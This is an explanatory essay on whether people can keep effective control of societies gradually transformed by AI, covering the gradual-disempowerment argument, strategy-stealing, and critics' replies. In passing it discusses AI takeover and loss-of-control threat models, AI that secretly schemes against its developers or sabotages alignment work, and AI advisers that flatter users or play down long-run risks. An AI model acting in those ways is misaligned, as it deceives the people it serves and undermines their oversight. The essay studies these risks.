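# Whether people can keep control of a society gradually transformed by AI, and what makes the change hard to reverse

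## What it means for people to stay in control

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) governance and political philosophy study whether people can stay in control of their societies, in the sense of setting their direction, as AI systems take over more of the work, advice and decisions that keep those societies running. Most writing on "loss of control" describes a takeover, in which a powerful system with the wrong goals escapes its makers' control. More recent writing considers slower change, in which nobody seizes power and the AI may do exactly what its users ask.

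### A city that stops writing its budget

Suppose a city council has legal power over the city's budget. In the first year, the finance office has an AI system draft the budget, and the council reviews it as it would any other draft. A few years later, the system compares several budgets and recommends one, which the council usually accepts with small changes. Eventually the system in effect sets the budget. No one in the finance office could write one without it, and the council approves it every autumn. The council's legal power has not changed. At which step did the council stop being in control?

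People probably don't lose control when AI drafts a budget. Something close to this has already happened. 93.1 Coast Country's *Palm Coast Mayor Drafts AI-Generated Budget Cut Framework* reports that in June 2026 a Florida mayor emailed his staff a plan for cuts that he had produced with AI. The mayor pointed out that the AI did not know about the city's stormwater fee, and the plan was only an outline for a resolution that the council could later vote on. A council doesn't lose control by voting on somebody else's draft, either. *Council Debates Seattle's Future Budget Sustainability* (Sundberg, 2026) reports that after Seattle's mayor proposed a budget built on fiscal discipline, the council's budget chair responded with a package that added more than $50 million of council priorities for 2027 alone.

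The yearly yes votes don't settle the matter either, since a council would vote yes whether it agreed or had no alternative. Whether it is in control depends on what would happen if its members wanted something else. Suppose they want to move a tenth of the road money into housing. If someone can work out a budget that does this, and the departments would follow it, the council is in control, however rarely it uses the power. If nobody can, it has lost control, and that may have happened without a vote, back in the recommending years, when the last analyst able to check the figures retired.

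The council kept its *formal authority*, the legal or nominal right to decide, but lost *effective control*. For a whole society, effective control is people's practical ability to set the society's direction and to change it later. Formal authority can outlast the ability to use it. The distinction is much older than AI. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) takes it from the sociologist Max Weber, who separated the right to issue a command from the probability that anyone will obey. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) warns that a human checkpoint can become a formality, particularly where people tend to accept whatever the machine produces, and that explanations and confidence scores have not reliably helped.

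A corporate case from May 2026 illustrates ceremonial approval. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo et al., 2026) describes how Starbucks Korea launched a "Tank Day" promotion on the anniversary of the 1980 Gwangju massacre, with a slogan that reportedly came from a generative AI tool. Seven people had reportedly taken the campaign through four stages of approval, some without opening the attachments, and someone then added the slogan without submitting it for approval. Offices commonly approve work without properly reviewing it, and AI gives them more work to approve.

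*Delegation* means letting an AI system do a task or make a decision while keeping the right to take it back. On paper, the council has only ever delegated. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that delegation alone does not disempower people, because they may still have effective decision rights, ways to replace the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. The city still has the right to decide, but it no longer has a way to replace the system.

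A *handover* is a deliberate transfer to AI of the final say over society's direction. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, describes its supporters as wanting an AI with ultimate control over the future of the species. A city could do something similar on a small scale by amending its charter. *Absorption* is an outcome in which people live on in a society that AI steers, but can no longer redirect it or leave it. This can happen without anyone choosing it. One city cannot absorb its residents, because they can move to the next town. But moving changes little if the next town, the state government and the banks that lend to both all run on similar AI systems.

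An AI system's *principal* is the person or body on whose behalf it acts, and an *aligned* AI does what its principal wants. The budget system could be aligned throughout. But the council, the mayor, the finance director who configures the system and the company that sells it may want different things, so it matters which of them is the principal. *The Authority Resolution Framework* argues that an AI agent with no ambition of its own is a perfect instrument for whoever sets its objective, its permitted actions and its data. If that person is the finance director, the council has lost control to another human being, as can happen in ordinary politics.

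### Control as setting and resetting goals

Chin and colleagues complain that even long treatments of loss of control seldom define control. They define being in control as being able to set goals that one can plausibly attain, and then to attain them reliably. The goals must also not be foregone conclusions, since nobody controls the sunrise by wanting it to happen. This last condition matters most for the city. If the recommended budget would take effect whatever the council members thought of it, the council does not control the budget, even though it gets exactly what it votes for each year.

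The definition comes with four requirements. A body in control must be able to set goals and change them when they fail or stop being worth pursuing. It needs a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. It needs enough capacity to handle the variety of problems its surroundings produce, which cybernetics calls requisite variety. And its parts must pursue goals that fit those of the whole. A council can fail any of these requirements separately. If it learns how the budget performed only from reports that the same system compiles, its sensing depends on the system it is supposed to check. If the state abolishes a large tax, the council needs people or tools able to rebuild the budget in weeks.

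An aligned AI meets the last requirement but doesn't guarantee the others, most importantly the ability to reset goals. Chin and colleagues describe organisations that adopt the goals an AI recommends without checking them against their own deeper priorities. Their stated objectives can then drift away from their values without any single decision being clearly wrong. If this happened to a city council, the AI would still do what the council wanted, but the council would have taken its goals from the AI's earlier recommendations.

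The paper also expresses the idea as a function, f(g, s), which takes a goal g and a system s for pursuing it. "System" here covers staff, institutions and habits as well as machines. The function returns "yes" if the goal is plausible and the system has a high chance of achieving it. A body controls a goal if the function returns "yes" for at least one system available to it. The council may therefore control "a balanced budget" but not "a balanced budget that puts housing before roads". On this reading, a body loses control when it can no longer achieve goals that it could once have achieved if it chose to. AI can also make new goals achievable, which is one reason its overall effect on human control is open to dispute.

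Inferred goals are a weak spot in the account. Chin and colleagues allow goals that nobody ever stated but that an observer infers from behaviour. For example, one might say that mathematics as a field aims at mathematical truths. A society steered by AI would show such goals too, and an observer could not tell from its behaviour alone whether people had set them.

### What "disempowerment" means

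In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2024) describes the same loss in terms of power. He separates power-over, the ability to get others to do what they otherwise wouldn't, from power-to, the capacity to do a broad range of things. Power over people does not always disempower them, as in his example of an honourable basketball coach who decides on training and positions with the team's consent and for the players' good.

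Bales distinguishes three kinds of disempowerment. Domination is illegitimate power over someone. Incapacitation is damage to people's ability to build good lives, with food, shelter, friends and some meaning. Disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation, and is the closest of the three to a loss of effective control. It can happen even while people live well. For example, Bales imagines humanity keeping most of the Earth's resources and a flourishing society, while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy and people have no say in it. He leaves it somewhat open whether this counts as disempowerment, because the answer depends partly on whether one thinks it is bad.

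Bales's definitions apply to the gradual case better than his arguments do. He assumes that AI systems seek and gain power, and he argues that this leads to disenfranchisement largely because the systems have "broadly-scoped" goals, meaning goals that cover long periods and large scales. A budget system need not have such goals. In a footnote, Bales allows that many systems with narrow goals might together disenfranchise people without aiming to, and the gradual case largely depends on this possibility. He sets it aside because modelling how many systems interact would take a separate paper.

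### Whether humanity ever had control

It is fairly easy to say what a council controls, but harder to say what humanity controls. Chin and colleagues observe that humanity has no defined seat of authority, no explicit objectives and no control loop that anyone designed. Humanity sometimes behaves as if it had such a control loop. Governments learned that certain chemicals were thinning the ozone layer, agreed to ban them and enforced the bans, and the layer has been gradually recovering. At other times, people go to war with each other instead of acting together.

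Majorities within a single country also often fail to get their way. If most citizens of a liberal democracy wanted a company to switch off a particular data centre, they would have no quick or reliable way to make that happen, because the law protects the company and slows the majority down, often for good reasons.

One objection, which Chin and colleagues trace to Lee (2021), is that people cannot lose control they never had. Watson and Brezovec (2025), whom Chin and colleagues also discuss, go further and call control over social systems a fantasy, because outsiders can disturb such a system but never command it. A milder objection is that people do have some influence, but wealth and large companies have long been eroding it, so AI would only continue an old trend.

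The objection is right about total control, which Chin and colleagues themselves call an illusion, but people still have partial control that they could lose. Citizens cannot order a data centre closed, but they can vote against the government that licensed it, refuse to work there, sue, or take their business elsewhere. Each act has a small effect, and officials and managers often adjust in advance because they expect such acts. If those acts stopped having any effect, people would lose a great deal of control, even though no single body ever held all of it.

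The milder version is harder to answer. If a few owners of AI companies gain the influence that everyone else loses, most people have lost control, but humanity has not on Bales's definition, since he counts even a lone dictator's whims as human influence. Claims about "human control" therefore have to specify whose control, and over what. Control is also hard to measure, because the natural test is whether society would have taken a different course if people had wanted something else, and that is hard to observe. Sienicki and Sienicki concede that there is no agreed measure of society's capacity to control AI. It is easier to argue that influence spread across many people can shrink than to show that it has shrunk by a given amount.

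### Three questions that come apart

Arguments about AI and control tend to conflate who decides, whether people fare well, and whether they can undo the arrangement. A city council that bankrupts its city through its own bad judgement is still in control while doing so. But if it approves an AI-generated budget without scrutiny, it may not be in control, even if the budget is excellent and residents get better bus services than ever.

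Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, reports a conversation with someone building AI at a large laboratory, who expected an AI to end up ruling humanity. He told her that this was not his preferred outcome, but that it was much better than everyone dying. He was judging the outcome by how people fare, whereas Teslo is concerned with who decides. She argues that even the optimistic visions leave little room for human self-determination. Sienicki and Sienicki likewise define permanent disempowerment so that people could survive and prosper materially while disempowered.

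An arrangement is *reversible in practice* if people can undo it without burdening those affected more than they can bear. The council could end its reliance on the system with one vote. It would then have to hire analysts, recover the data and run the city on rough estimates for a year or two, while residents put up with late repairs and closed libraries. Klarna, a payments company, made a similar reversal on a smaller scale. According to Chin and colleagues, the firm reported that an AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer-service agents and slowed its hiring, then found that quality had dropped badly in unusual cases and committed to rehiring. Klarna could still find people who knew how to do the job, but a society that changed its mind after a generation might not be able to.

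Chin and colleagues put most weight on whether control can be recovered, since people and institutions lose control of things all the time. That seems right for the long run, because people who can still undo an arrangement can correct mistakes about who should decide or what is good for them.

### Gradual change, and four views of where it leads

"Gradual" in this debate means over years or decades, without a single seizure of power. Chin and colleagues describe a build-up of local decisions to delegate, many of them rational for whoever makes them, which Kulveit and colleagues (2025) named gradual disempowerment. The effects can still be severe, and gradual change gives people no clear moment to resist, as a coup does. The council never held a meeting at which anyone proposed giving up the budget.

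Four views compete over where such a process leads and what to do about it:

- People lose control by default, because institutions that no longer need them gradually stop responding to them, even if nobody intends it.
- People keep control if AI serves them, because aligned systems can inform them, act for them and keep watch on other systems.
- People should hand control over on purpose, because a good enough AI would steer better than they would, or at least better than the realistic alternatives.
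- People keep control only by holding AI back, a view close to that of Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, who knows of no plan that avoids a handover without being at least as bad, except not building superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than people) in the first place.

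## The view that people lose control once they are no longer needed

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, January 2025) makes the most developed argument that people lose control by default. Its authors presented a shorter version, *Position* (2025), at the International Conference on Machine Learning that July. The paper argues that economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well because these could not run without people. If AI can do the work better and more cheaply, that reason disappears, even if no AI seeks power or deceives anyone.

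### Influence that comes from being needed

On this account, people influence large institutions in two ways. Explicit influence is deliberate action to get a result, such as voting or choosing what to buy. Implicit influence comes from the fact that institutions need people to work, fight, pay tax and create. An army can fire on a crowd only if its soldiers are willing, and a factory owner with no interest in anyone's welfare still has to pay enough for workers to turn up. The soldiers and workers have this influence even if they have no plan for society. Kulveit and colleagues think people find implicit influence hard to recognise because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

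In the city where an AI system took over writing the budget, the council had explicit influence through its yearly vote. The analysts had implicit influence, because a mayor who wanted to hide a deficit needed someone in the finance office to go along with it. After the last analyst retired, the council still had its vote, but the mayor no longer needed anyone's cooperation to hide a deficit.

Explicit influence also depends on implicit influence. Governments respect election results partly because citizens who felt cheated could strike, withhold taxes or refuse to serve. But a strike poses little threat when nobody needs the strikers' work. So if institutions come to rely less on people, both kinds of influence should weaken.

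Being needed has never guaranteed people decent treatment, as slavery on plantations shows. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that societies have seized property, revoked rights and committed genocide while still depending on human beings. They claim only that this dependence limited mistreatment, because people kept some influence and systems that failed to support basic human needs eventually collapsed. A society that ran on AI could keep functioning even if it failed to meet those needs.

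### The six claims

When the authors call an economy or a government "aligned", they mean that it broadly rewards and produces what people want. This is looser than the sense in which an AI system is aligned with its principal. Their argument has six claims:

1. Governments, markets and other large systems serve people fairly well, but nothing about them guarantees this.
2. Two things keep them doing so: people's deliberate choices as voters and customers, and the systems' reliance on human labour and thought.
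3. If the systems come to rely less on people, both of these weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do, which makes the outcomes worse.
5. The systems depend on one another, so a failure in one can aggravate failures in the others. A rich industry can influence the rules it works under and become richer.
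6. If several systems drift together, people will probably end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes in any meaningful way. In the extreme, they could not even keep themselves alive.

80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment*, a problem profile from a career advice nonprofit, suggests that these systems have served people fairly well so far. It concedes wars and pollution but points out that humanity has become more numerous, richer and longer-lived. *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, a critical essay, replies that the whole framework depends on this starting point. If societies serve people less well than the framework's authors suppose, the feedback meant to correct mistakes may already be weak, and proposals for protecting it may protect very little. The framework's authors say they only want to show that AI threatens whatever alignment exists. That is enough to argue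 that things would get worse, but it leaves open how much people stand to lose.

The fourth claim doesn't depend on people losing their jobs. Suppose a lender rewards its sales staff for every loan they sell. Some will still refuse to sell one to a pensioner who can't repay it. An AI system told to maximise loans may sell it anyway. A developer could train the system to refuse, but the lender would then have a reason to buy a different one. 80,000 Hours adds that AI may replace people in some roles partly because it follows instructions more ruthlessly.

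The claims are worded cautiously. Reliance on people might fall, systems might drift, and one failure can aggravate another. Only the last step is called "likely", and only if the earlier ones have happened. A reader could therefore accept every claim and still think this route to disempowerment improbable.

### The economy, culture and the state

Most people earn their income by working, and most firms ultimately depend on customers who earn wages. A company that wants to grow therefore has to make things people want and pay people to make them. Workers can also refuse jobs they think harmful, or report an employer who breaks the law. This arrangement largely survived earlier machines because workers who lost one kind of job could move to another that machines couldn't do, but AI may eventually leave few such jobs.

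Kulveit and colleagues give several reasons why firms would replace workers with AI. A firm that keeps its staff while rivals automate may lose its customers to them. A human expert takes years to train, but a firm can copy a capable AI system for the cost of the computing. Minimum wages, payroll taxes and safety rules add to the cost of employees but mostly don't apply to software. Once employers and students expect AI to take over an occupation, they have less reason to invest in training for it, so human workers may fall behind before AI is good enough to replace them.

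The economic outcome could take a milder or a harsher form. In the milder one, people are richer than today but own a shrinking share of a much larger economy, in which automated firms sell mostly to each other and people have little say over what gets made. In the harsher one, automated industries outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people cannot afford what they need to live. On this view, human extinction is plausible at that point, because keeping people alive and well takes many resources. Much depends on who owns the automated firms. A pensioner with shares in them could do very well without a job, as long as the law protects the shares.

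Culture depended on people even more completely, since until recently it could spread only through them. That dependence limited how harmful culture could become, because a belief that ruined everyone who held it would run out of believers. AI systems now write, compose, recommend and keep people company, and they can pass ideas to one another with no person in between. A company can use them to try thousands of versions of a message and keep whichever one holds attention longest. 80,000 Hours imagines media companies using AI to make increasingly addictive content that changes what people want and is later used for political persuasion.

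At the end of this process people would still have songs, friends and opinions, but AI would produce most of what they read and hear, and ideas could spread without doing people any good. People can get everything they want from an economy and still be steered by it, if it has also shaped their wants. Chin and colleagues' requirement that people be able to reset their own goals would be hard to check in such a society, because people might never try to change direction, and it would be hard to tell whether they were content or had absorbed the goals on offer.

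Governments need citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and they have to worry about revolt. AI could reduce the need for citizens in each of these roles. Taxes on AI companies' profits can replace taxes on wages. Automated weapons and surveillance can replace soldiers and police who might have refused an order, and software can replace officials who might have leaked a document or deliberately worked slowly. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a state that gets most of its revenue from AI profits will have little incentive to ensure that its citizens have representation. Such a state would be comparable to one that depends on oil revenue.

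Elections might well continue in such a state. But officials could find, as in the 80,000 Hours account, that they don't understand the AI systems running key services well enough to change what those systems do. Citizens would keep their formal authority over the government, but it could function without them and could take away their rights without losing much.

### One loop through all three

Any one of these three ties might survive if the other two held. Voters could tax AI firms to support people's incomes, or customers could insist on dealing with human beings. Kulveit and colleagues think such defences are fragile because pressure on one system spreads to the others. Here is how that might go in an imaginary country:

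1. Insurance companies replace most of their claims staff with AI. Wages fall and profits rise.
2. The insurers spend some of the extra profit on lobbying against a bill that would require a person to decide every claim. They also pay for advertising that presents human claims handlers as slow and inconsistent.
3. The public gets used to automated decisions, and fewer voters know anyone who does the job. Support for the bill fades.
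4. The government now collects more tax from the insurers' profits than it ever did from their clerks' wages. It drops the bill.
5. Banks and hospitals see that no such law is coming and automate similar jobs. They then have profits to spend on the next campaign, against a workforce with less money and less to bargain with.

Nobody in this story seizes power, and the advertising may even be accurate. Anyone who tried to intervene at one step would meet resistance from the people involved in the others. For example, if the government passed the bill anyway, the insurers would have the motive and the money to get it repealed.

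A loop like this does not always end with people losing all their influence. Suppose that each loss of influence leads to a further loss *r* times as large. If *r* is 0.5, a first loss of 10 units leads to another 5, then 2.5, and the total approaches 20. For any *r* below 1, the total approaches the first loss divided by (1 − *r*), so at 0.9 it is ten times the first loss. If *r* is 1 or more, the losses continue until people have no influence left. The argument for complete disempowerment therefore needs strong loops or a large first loss. The authors describe how the loops work but do not estimate their strength.

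### Why aligning each AI is not enough

AI that does what its owner wants would not necessarily prevent this loss of control, because owners compete with one another. Kulveit and colleagues say that methods of aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions "are not sufficient".

Two hypothetical insurers each have a perfectly aligned AI adviser. If both keep their staff, each earns a profit of 10. If only one automates, it earns 14 and the other earns 4. If both automate, they cut prices to compete and each earns 8. Both advisers truthfully recommend automating, because it is more profitable for each firm whether or not the other automates. Each firm then earns 8 instead of 10, and the staff lose their jobs. Better advice about what is good for each firm separately wouldn't change this.

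80,000 Hours describes a similar scenario in which people lose control gradually. The first firms and politicians to adopt AI do well and don't feel disempowered, and their success encourages competitors to follow. Later, a corporate board tries to change direction against its AI's advice, and the share price falls sharply because the AI had the better strategy. The board could still overrule the AI, but its members would probably soon lose their seats.

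A truthful AI adviser could also tell both insurers that they would gain from an agreement to keep their staff, and could help them negotiate and enforce it. Those who expect aligned AI to keep people in control place much of their hope in this kind of help. It would do less for the claims staff, who may own no powerful AI and take no part in the negotiation. The insurers and their shareholders might prefer an agreement to automate more slowly, or just to stop cutting prices.

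### What makes the loss hard to undo

Kulveit and colleagues call the outcome "effectively irreversible" because people would need the influence they had already lost to win it back. Workers who are no longer needed have little leverage when they strike, and a public that depends on AI-run services cannot switch them off without going hungry. *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* describes a 2026 paper by Subramanyam Sahoo, which adds that people delegate more to AI because it is more efficient than they are, so their own skills decline and they become less and less able to resist.

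In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, written for the research organisation RAND, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) try to make this loss of control measurable. They use social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn individual preferences into decisions. A coalition is decisive if its members can settle a question when they agree, and minimal if losing any one member would stop it being decisive. On a council of nine that decides by simple majority, any five members form a minimal decisive coalition, so there are 126 such coalitions. They propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how small the minimal ones are and who belongs to them.

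They identify three ways in which AI can reduce human agency, and all of them could happen to the council:

- **Fewer people decide.** The nine members hand the budget to a committee of three, in which any two can settle it. The 126 minimal coalitions shrink to three.
- **AI gains a share of the decision.** A new rule says that no budget can pass unless the finance system certifies it. There are still 126 minimal coalitions, but each now consists of five people and the system.
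- **AI sets the agenda.** All nine members vote as before, but only on the budgets that the system puts in front of them.

In the model's end state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. In the city, this coalition could be the finance system alone or the mayor alone, so reaching the end state does not by itself mean that AI has taken over from people.

Moon and Boudreaux treat this end state as the point at which the change becomes irreversible, and recommend measuring how far away it is. They also recommend that organisations check whether they could restore human decision-making if necessary, which would mean keeping the required expertise and institutions in place. The mathematics describes the end state, but it cannot establish that any actual society is moving towards it or rule out that people could create a second decisive coalition, as they have sometimes done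 by overthrowing a dictator.

### Earlier versions of the idea

Others had described something close to gradual disempowerment before the 2025 paper. AI researcher Paul Christiano's essay "What failure looks like" (2019), which Kulveit and colleagues quote, includes a scenario in which AI gets better at achieving goals that are easy to measure, such as raising reported satisfaction or reducing recorded crime. These goals gradually diverge from what people care about, and people become less able to steer society. Kaj Sotala, another writer on AI risk, described power shifting gradually to AI as organisations left more decisions to it.

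Christiano's version puts more weight on AI pursuing the wrong targets. The 2025 paper includes that problem but adds the loss of implicit influence, which could happen even if the targets were good. *The Intelligence Curse*, by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, also from 2025, has a very similar thesis. *A gradual disempowerment reading list* summarizes that thesis as the claim that if states and companies don't need people, they won't care about them.

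### The argument in 2026

The idea reached a wider audience in October 2026 through CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*, which reported researchers' view that the time to prepare is now. One of them called it "a civilization-scale problem". According to Landymore (2026), in *Experts Warn of Humans Becoming Empty Vessels Controlled by AI*, Jay Chooi told CBS that gradual disempowerment is at the very top of his list of concerns, and that many people feel powerless about it because a solution would take effort from the whole of society. Chooi runs Robocurve, a company that evaluates the role of robots in workplaces. These are informed opinions about a risk that don't add evidence that the process is under way.

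The paper's website still says that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process. The paper does propose measuring human and AI influence, taxing AI revenue, requiring human oversight, and building AI delegates that represent people's interests while staying competitive. It also calls for research on "ecosystem alignment", meaning ways to keep a whole society of people and AI systems serving human values. The first proposals are fairly ordinary policy, but by the paper's own argument, AI companies would have the money and the motive to weaken them.

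80,000 Hours is more hesitant. It is "very uncertain" about how likely the various scenarios are, and it wants more people to work on clarifying the problem. It allows that some versions could look like a utopia, with people flourishing under benevolent AI management, and that humanity might one day choose to leave the future to AI successors it considers worthy. But it worries that people could hand over control unintentionally, in a way few of them would endorse.

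### Where critics think the argument is weakest

Critics say there are too few concrete scenarios, especially ones showing how the people at the top would lose control. Davidson (2025), in *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, accepts that gradual change could concentrate power but sees little argument that everyone would lose it. A few countries and companies are likely to dominate AI, and perhaps dozens of people control them. Davidson questions why these people would compete so hard, or accept such extreme cultural drift, that they too lost control. If their AI were aligned, they could ask it whether they were heading for catastrophe and get a truthful answer.

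The story of the corporate board has a serious gap. It shows how competition could constrain one company's directors, but not how the leaders of the two or three most powerful organisations in the world would lose their power. If they kept it, humanity would not have lost control on Bales's definition, though nearly everyone else might find it hard to tell this apart from a loss of control. Davidson himself treats the concentration of power as a real danger, though he worries more about coups carried out with AI.

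Critics also object that the argument includes no feedback loop that works in people's favour. If automation made a country much richer, voters could demand a share of the profits, use the money to support parties and newspapers that defended their interests, and win a larger share at the next election. Better AI advice could help them do it. One reason 80,000 Hours gives for thinking these problems may solve themselves is that advanced AI might help people through them. Kulveit and colleagues consider people using the state to protect their economic position, but expect companies to use their growing wealth to oppose those efforts. They don't explain why the companies' loop would be stronger than the voters' in a democracy where most voters stand to lose their jobs.

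## The view that AI which serves people keeps them in control

When *Gradual Disempowerment* came out, several researchers objected that it had left out an obvious remedy, which was for people to ask their AI systems where things were heading. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, made this objection in online comments on the paper. He accepts that AI may end up doing nearly all the work and making most of the decisions, but he doubts that everyone would lose control as a result, provided that each AI system does what the person or organization it works for wants and that making it do so adds little to the cost. Duvenaud, a computer scientist and co-author of the paper, conceded that Greenblatt had raised "an obvious objection that we didn't directly address".

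### What a loyal adviser would change

In the city that stopped writing its budget, nobody told the council what it was losing. Suppose that, back when the finance system only recommended budgets, one council member had an AI adviser aligned with her rather than the finance office. She asks what will happen if the council carries on like this, and it tells her that the last analyst able to check the figures retires in March, that the council will then have no practical way to get a different budget, and that two salaries a year would prevent this. She could vote for the two salaries just to keep her own power, without caring about the future of humanity.

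Greenblatt's argument relies on this kind of selfishness much more than on cooperation. Shareholders, board members and officials want to keep their power, so if their advisers say that a new structure would take it away, they will choose a different one. They would lose everything only by making a huge mistake by their own standards, despite having a capable adviser to point it out.

David Krueger, another co-author of the paper, replied that asking for advice is too slow, because once AI can simulate a meeting in seconds, a company that gives its directors a week to think will lose to one that doesn't. Greenblatt is happy to let the AI run the company. He cares instead about who ultimately gets to spend the profits and whether the owners can still vote for a change if things go badly. The owners' control is fairly limited, since they couldn't do the AI's job themselves, but it is still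 effective as long as a vote to replace the AI would work.

Another critic of the paper listed three conditions under which complete disempowerment looks unlikely:

- Developers who want to stop their AI systems from telling serious lies or tampering with measurements can do so fairly easily.
- No powerful society gives AI systems strong property rights before it is confident that they share human values.
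- No country finds itself in a war that seems worth fighting even at the risk of destroying humanity or using up all its resources.

If all three hold, owners know what their AI is doing, politicians can see when a policy is failing, and humans collect the money. The critic was not sure they would hold. He thought there was perhaps a 20% chance that AI able to replace people would scheme, meaning that it would secretly work against its developers. He also thought, for the reasons the paper gives, that a society that lost any of the three would struggle to get it back.

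One of the paper's authors answered that the first condition could hold without helping much. A business can do a lot of harm without lying, by pursuing its targets ruthlessly or by choosing which true facts to mention. The author expected the second condition to fail first, and in practice more than in law. Competition would push companies to give AI systems more and more decisions, whether or not the law allowed an AI to own things.

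So far this protects people who already have some power. Greenblatt (2025), in *The best approaches for mitigating “the intelligence curse” (or gradual disempowerment)*, wants everyone to have an AI representative that is both aligned with them and as capable as the competition. It would invest their savings, warn them when shareholders were losing control of their company or voters of their government, and tell them when they were making a mistake by their own standards. He thinks this would resolve most of the problem if it came early enough. To make this possible, he proposes a law or norm requiring AI companies to let outside firms retrain their models, much as some countries require telecoms companies to open their networks to rivals. The outside firms could then compete to sell the AI most loyal to its user.

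### Copying the winning strategy

An AI that represents people is only useful if it can keep up with AI systems that represent nobody. *The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) makes the case that it could. Christiano considers a world with some unaligned AI, meaning AI with goals that people don't share. The assumption is that whatever such an AI does to gain influence over the long-run future, a similarly sized group of people can do something analogous and gain about as much.

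For example, suppose an unaligned AI works out that the best way to become powerful is to buy land near power stations and build data centres on it. People with the same amount of money and equally good AI can do the same, even if they don't yet know what they want the data centres for. Christiano uses the term "flexible influence" for things like money, land and computing power that will be useful for whatever their owners later decide to do. If people can copy every strategy in this way, their share of influence at the end should be about the same as their share of resources at the start.

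People's share of influence over the future might be somewhat smaller than their share of resources, because they also want to enjoy life now. In Christiano's example, people hold 99% of the world's resources and spend a tenth of them on influencing the future, while an unaligned AI holds 1% and spends all of it. People then spend 9.9% of the world's resources on influence and the AI spends 1%, so the AI's share of the influence is 1 / 10.9, or about 9%.

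Christiano calls this a one-time advantage because it comes entirely from how much each side initially invested. After that, both sides can invest equally well. If both investments grow a hundredfold, people have 990 units and the AI has 100, so its share is still about 9%. The majority might even regain some of that share, for instance by taxing savers. In Christiano's example, the AI's share doesn't help it gain a larger one, unlike in the loops that Kulveit and colleagues describe, where each loss of influence makes the next more likely.

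That result depends on people not spending any of the 9.9 units. If they withdraw 1% of their fund each year to live on while the AI reinvests everything, the AI's share rises from 9% to about 22% after a century and 67% after three centuries, even with identical returns. A small recurring cost that only people pay is therefore enough to turn the one-time loss into a continuing decline. Much of the disagreement between Greenblatt and his critics is about whether such costs exist.

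Christiano introduced strategy-stealing as an assumption for the sake of argument and has never treated it as established. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI risk, objected that even a one-time loss could deprive people of much of the future's potential value. He also saw a conflict between obedience and success, because people make mistakes, and an AI that defers to its user's mistakes will do worse than an AI with no user to defer to. It is also unclear how an AI and its user could copy a subtle strategy that the user can't understand.

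Christiano answered that the user's instructions can be very broad. Instead of telling the AI to start a car company, she can tell it to make her money and to make sure she stays in control of the company and its profits, then leave the strategy to the AI. That seems a good answer to the worry about understanding, but it helps less if she gives bad instructions. Christiano said he was particularly worried that people would entrust what they own to an unaligned AI because doing so seemed sensible at the time.

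### People who don't ask, or don't listen

Powerful people already have access to excellent advice and often ignore it. Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, gives the example of Hugo Chávez, who could have consulted the world's best economists before imposing price controls in Venezuela. They would all have told him not to, so either he didn't ask, he didn't listen, or he wanted something other than what was best for Venezuela. Byrnes wonders why Chávez would have treated an AI any differently. People also choose their advisers, and someone who doesn't want to hear that he is wrong can pick an AI that flatters him.

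Defenders of the view can reply that the people who do listen will keep their influence. If only one person in a hundred listened, people's influence over the future might shrink a hundredfold, but it would not disappear, and the listeners could help others catch up.

In *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, Davidson tried to build the best case against his own position and found it more convincing than he expected. He imagines about twenty leading AI companies, with hundreds of smaller firms adapting their models. The AI systems don't seek power, but they aren't fully truthful either, and customers come to prefer the ones that play down the long-run risks. When careful studies show that these systems give worse advice, their users dismiss the findings as attacks on them. Some sensible people still want the truth, but their number shrinks each year, and they have to use the same flawed AI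 as everyone else to keep their share of the economy.

This story requires AI that is aligned well enough not to seize power but not well enough to warn people properly. Davidson doubts that such a halfway state would last. Meanwhile, millions of very fast AI systems would be working on alignment. If they were reasonably well aligned, they would make progress, and better-aligned systems would then do better alignment work. If they were badly misaligned, they might sabotage the work, and the danger would be an ordinary AI takeover. He also points out that a gradual problem gives people time to study it and respond. But people can respond only while they still have enough influence, which Kulveit and colleagues expect them to lose.

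### Whose adviser is it?

Jan Kulveit, the paper's lead author, thinks the critics have skipped the question of whom a government's AI systems are aligned with. Ordinary citizens are not in control if the systems serve either the state as an institution or a particular person, such as the president. In the first case, the officials nominally in charge may end up approving whatever the systems produce. In the second, a republic has become something close to a personal dictatorship.

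Kulveit also thinks the critics overestimate how much power leaders have today. A chief executive or prime minister gets status and money, but mostly in exchange for serving the organisation's interests. He gives the British tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, as an example of where this can end. Medieval kings could influence and spend the customs that its predecessors collected. Its officials still collect revenue in the king's name, but he now has almost no say over it.

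Another participant in the discussion objected that British kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed, and James II was deposed. Later kings gave way partly because they knew what had happened to the earlier ones. On this reading, the history looks more like a violent takeover followed by some prudent surrenders. Davidson asks why the officials wouldn't see the change coming and adjust the AI's goals. He also asks why an AI that really did serve the state wouldn't pursue the state's official purposes, which include protecting its people.

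Greenblatt expects people who run organisations to be too savvy to put in charge an AI that answers to a mission statement rather than to them. That seems plausible for a company with one dominant owner, but it is harder to apply to a ministry, where no single person has the right to the AI's loyalty and giving it to one of them would be an abuse of power. Kulveit adds that an honest AI adviser may not be free to help. He imagines one telling its user that people are losing control and that only a massive reform of government would stop it, then declining to say more because the government's own AI systems are supervising the conversation.

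### A few people with everyone else's power

Davidson concludes that the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either need misaligned AI or end with a few people in power, which would still leave most people without control. He can imagine everyone losing control even if alignment is solved, but he offers a rough personal guess that this is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

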